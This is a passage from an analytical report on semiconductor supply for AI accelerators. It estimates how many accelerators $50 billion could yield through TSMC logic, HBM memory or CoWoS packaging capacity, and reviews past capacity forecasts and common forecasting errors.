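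| Cost of DRAM with stacking, per 1,000 | $0.25 billion | 7.1 million | $0.5 billion | 4.6 million |
| DRAM wafers per million accelerators | 234,000 | 6.9 million | 392,000 | 5.1 million |
| Ramp | 12 months | 6.7 million | 24 months | 5.0 million |
| Cost of 3 nm capacity, per 1,000 | $0.7 billion | 6.4 million | $1.5 billion | 5.1 million |
| Cost of CoWoS capacity, per 1,000 | $0.07 billion | 5.9 million | $0.2 billion | 5.6 million |

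The start date has the largest effect on how many accelerators the money buys. A one-year delay reduces the number by more than a 50 per cent rise in the price of logic capacity does. The figure of 156,000 wafers is for complete Rubin systems, whose other chips also need 3 nm wafers, so a buyer who wants whole racks can expect about a third fewer accelerators for the same money.

### Spending the $50 billion on chips instead

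A buyer could spend the same $50 billion on accelerators in 2027 without paying for any factories. Suppose the average accelerator costs $25,000, less than a Rubin because the average includes cheaper chips. The baseline of 26 million would then cost $650 billion, and the new buyer would raise total spending by 7.7 per cent.

At the old price, $50 billion would buy 2 million accelerators. But if the one-year supply elasticity is 0.1, the price rises by 7 per cent and output by 0.7 per cent, or about 180,000 accelerators. The new buyer gets almost 1.9 million, and other buyers get 1.7 million fewer. At an elasticity of zero, every accelerator the new buyer gets would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

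Manufacturers might later spend some of the money on factories. If they invested a tenth of it, they could add capacity for about 330,000 accelerators a year, though most of that capacity would come after 2029.

### Spending it all on one input

Spending the whole $50 billion on one input would buy far more capacity than the other two could match:

| Input | Wafers a month added | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
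| 3 nm logic | 50,000 | 11.5 million Rubins a year |
| HBM, including base dies | 131,000 DRAM wafers | 5.1 million |
| CoWoS | 500,000 | 71 million |

HBM probably ran out before packaging in late 2026, in which case more packaging capacity would not have raised output. If TSMC's CoWoS capacity was only 90,000 wafers a month, the lowest estimate, roughly $1.5 billion of extra packaging could have raised output by about 2 million accelerators a year before HBM ran out, and the other $48.5 billion would have bought machines that sat idle.

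Memory has more room to grow. If TSMC's packaging capacity was 130,000 wafers a month, extra HBM could have supported about 3.5 million more accelerators a year before packaging ran out. That much HBM capacity would cost about $35 billion. But a memory fab begun in 2027 would open in late 2029, and there may be no spare packaging capacity by then. Converting DRAM lines to HBM could put the spare packaging capacity to use much sooner.

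Extra spending on logic chips does not increase accelerator output while memory is scarcer. Logic may be the limit for complete Rubin systems, in which case 50,000 more 3 nm wafers a month could support up to 3.8 million more accelerators a year.

### TSMC's spending and its capacity

TSMC's record gives a check on both the costs and the delays. The CoWoS figures are the estimates given earlier.

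| Year | Capital spending | Change | CoWoS wafers a month at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | −16% | 15,000–17,500 |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% | 30,000–35,000 |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% | 70,000 |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | +47–56% | 130,000 |

TSMC cut its capital spending in 2023 and again in 2024, just as the AI boom began. If a fab takes two to three years to build, those cuts help explain why 3 nm wafers were in short supply in 2026. CoWoS capacity doubled in 2024 even though total capital spending fell, because packaging accounts for such a small share of the budget.

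TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in iNews24. Tom's Hardware reports much faster growth in the capacity that matters to AI. The table also includes TrendForce's forecast for HBM.

| Measure | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity combined | 25% | 2022–2027 |
| TSMC's 2 nm-class capacity | 70% | to 2028 |
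| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | 80% | 2022–2027 |
| TSMC's wafers for AI accelerators | 82% (11-fold in total) | 2022–2026 |
| HBM shipments, in bits | 50–60% | 2027 |

The rates differ mainly because TSMC still makes many wafers on older processes, where capacity hardly grows. If 5 nm and 3 nm were a quarter of its wafers and grew by 25 per cent while the rest stayed flat, total capacity would grow by about 6 per cent. Capacity on a new process also grows quickly in percentage terms because it starts from almost nothing. Converting a 5 nm line to 3 nm increases 3 nm capacity without increasing the total.

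Between 2022 and 2026, the number of wafers used for AI accelerators grew 11-fold, while combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity grew about 2.4-fold. If all the AI wafers had come from those lines, AI's share of their capacity would have risen by a factor of 4.5. The comparison is rough, since many accelerators in 2022 used 7 nm wafers, but most of the growth must have come from AI taking a larger share of capacity. That share cannot keep rising at the same rate, because AI chips already take more than half of 3 nm output.

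SK Hynix shows the same pattern. It plans to expand its total memory capacity by about 15 per cent a year, but HBM shipments are expected to grow much faster, partly because makers are also converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

#### Were the assumed costs right?

TSMC's 5 nm capacity was well over 120,000 wafers a month in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis. Growth of 25 per cent a year from 120,000 adds about 173,000 wafers a month of 5 nm and 3 nm capacity by 2026. TSMC also added roughly 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, the lower of two estimates that TrendForce reports for the end of the year.

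From 2022 to 2025, TSMC spent $137 billion. If three-quarters of that went to advanced processes, as in its 2026 budget, the new capacity cost about $0.4 billion per 1,000 wafers a month. Including half of the 2026 budget raises this to about $0.5 billion. At the central estimate of $1 billion, this spending would have bought only about half the capacity that TSMC actually added.

Extra fabs in 2027 will probably cost more than that average. TSMC got some of its 3 nm wafers by converting 5 nm lines, which reuses most of the tools, and it bought many of its machines before the latest price rises. But even a cost of $0.45 billion would only raise the capacity that the $50 billion buys from 3.3 million accelerators a year to 4 million, because most of the money would still go to memory.

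The memory cost is harder to check. SK Hynix's capital spending in 2026 will be in the high 40 trillions of won, according to Money Today, or roughly $33 billion. If the company makes about 500,000 DRAM wafers a month and adds 15 per cent a year, it spends about $0.44 billion for each extra 1,000 wafers a month. That overstates the cost of DRAM capacity alone, because the budget also covers flash memory, stacking plants and buildings for later years. The central estimate of $0.35 billion is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and this cost affects the result more than any other.

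### Higher revenue and more chips

TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44 per cent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. If its total capacity grows by 8 per cent, near the top of its historical range, revenue per wafer of capacity will rise by a third. Price rises of 5 to 10 per cent on its most advanced processes explain only a small part of this. Fuller factories, higher packaging revenue and a larger share of wafers from expensive processes also contribute.

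TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) gives the price of a 2 nm wafer as up to $30,000. If a customer switches from 3 nm wafers, at an assumed $20,000 each, to the same number of 2 nm wafers at $30,000, TSMC's revenue from that customer rises by 50 per cent. Part of the increase reflects the greater number of transistors on each 2 nm wafer, but a forecaster who counts it as a 50 per cent increase in supply will badly overestimate the growth.

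Revenue can still give a useful estimate of volume when the price per wafer is known. Wafers brought in about 84 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that share, TSMC earned about $3.1 billion from 2 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2026. At $30,000 each, that is about 103,000 wafers, or 34,000 a month. Estimates of 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026 are higher, at 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, but they are compatible with this figure because the wafers TSMC sold in the third quarter entered the factory months earlier, when fewer lines were running. A forecast that used year-end capacity as output for the year would have been too high by more than a factor of two.

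The volume estimates for CoWoS are more consistent. Investors expected TSMC to process about 1.3 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). That averages 108,000 a month, which is believable given that TSMC went from 70,000 to 130,000 a month during the year. At the article's price of about $10,000 a wafer, CoWoS revenue would be about $13 billion.

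The memory estimate needs the most care because memory prices have moved so much. Epoch AI avoids using prices by adding up the memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, a total that has grown 4.1-fold a year. But this measure overstates growth in the number of chips, since each new accelerator has faster memory than the last.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on the supply of AI chips. That was right for 2025, when, by Epoch AI's later estimate, AI chips used most of the world's CoWoS and HBM but little of its advanced logic. The study was less useful for 2026, when 3 nm wafers also became scarce.

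The study also forecast that by 2030 there would be enough chips for one training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It is too early to judge this forecast, but the growth it requires can be compared with past growth. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the largest training run used a fifth of all AI chips, the world would need 500 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, so the total would have to double every year.

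Recent growth makes that possible. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that shipments of the TPUs Google develops with Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One supplier added more than an eighth of January's world total in three months. Much of this growth comes from better chips, so factories do not need to double their output every year to sustain it.

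Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 were mostly too low:

| Forecast | Wafers a month at end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| August 2024, DIGITIMES | 70,000–80,000 |
| End of 2024, SemiWiki | 90,000–110,000 |
| June 2025, DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| Estimate in 2026 | 130,000 |

Chen and Shen made the August 2024 forecast in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, and Nenni made the SemiWiki one in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The June 2025 forecast was lower than Nenni's even though it came later. Digitimes expected weaker Nvidia shipments and US export restrictions to slow growth, so it misjudged demand more than TSMC's ability to build. Packaging tools take less than a year to arrive and start work, so TSMC had time to order more after June 2025. TSMC could not have corrected a similar mistake about 3 nm fabs so quickly. However, if the lowest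 estimates for 2026 are right, the June 2025 forecast was almost exactly correct.

TSMC made the opposite mistake about when the shortage would end. In July 2023 Wei expected CoWoS supply to become less tight towards the end of 2024. A year later he hoped for relief in 2026. In October 2025 TSMC was still trying to narrow the gap in 2026, according to a transcript summary on StatementDog (2025), and in July 2026 packaging was still limiting its customers' growth. TSMC had roughly doubled its capacity each year, as promised, but customers' orders grew faster, so its statements were a good guide to supply but not to whether supply would meet demand.

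### Common mistakes

Many poor forecasts count announced spending as capacity. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. At $1–1.5 billion per 1,000 wafers a month, $100 billion would pay for 67,000 to 100,000 wafers a month if it all went to fabs, but some will go to packaging plants. Wei also gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

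Announced costs may not cover the same things. SemiAnalysis compared TSMC's first Arizona fab with three phases in Tainan that were four times as large but only 40 per cent more expensive. The Arizona fab seemed to cost almost three times as much per wafer, but its figure covered all spending from 2021 to 2029, while the Tainan figure covered only initial construction and equipment.

Ignoring the baseline makes new money look more productive than it is. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg already forecast that TSMC will spend $75 billion in 2027, on average, according to Wallstreetcn. That is $13 billion above the midpoint of the 2026 plan. If a government or an AI company announces a $13 billion fund for TSMC's fabs and TSMC then spends $75 billion, the fund may have added nothing to what TSMC would have spent anyway.

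Wafer counts are also easy to confuse with accelerator counts. Dataquest's *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA* gives a 2026 forecast of 678,000 CoWoS wafers and more than 7.4 million GPUs, or about 11 GPUs per wafer. That ratio is close to the 12 Rubins per wafer used here, but it will fall as packages get larger.

Growth rates can cause larger errors than any of these. TrendForce's article on CoWoS prices says TSMC's advanced packaging capacity will grow by about 80 per cent from 2022 to 2027. Tom's Hardware gives the CoWoS figure as 80 per cent a year, which would multiply capacity by 19 over five years rather than by 1.8.
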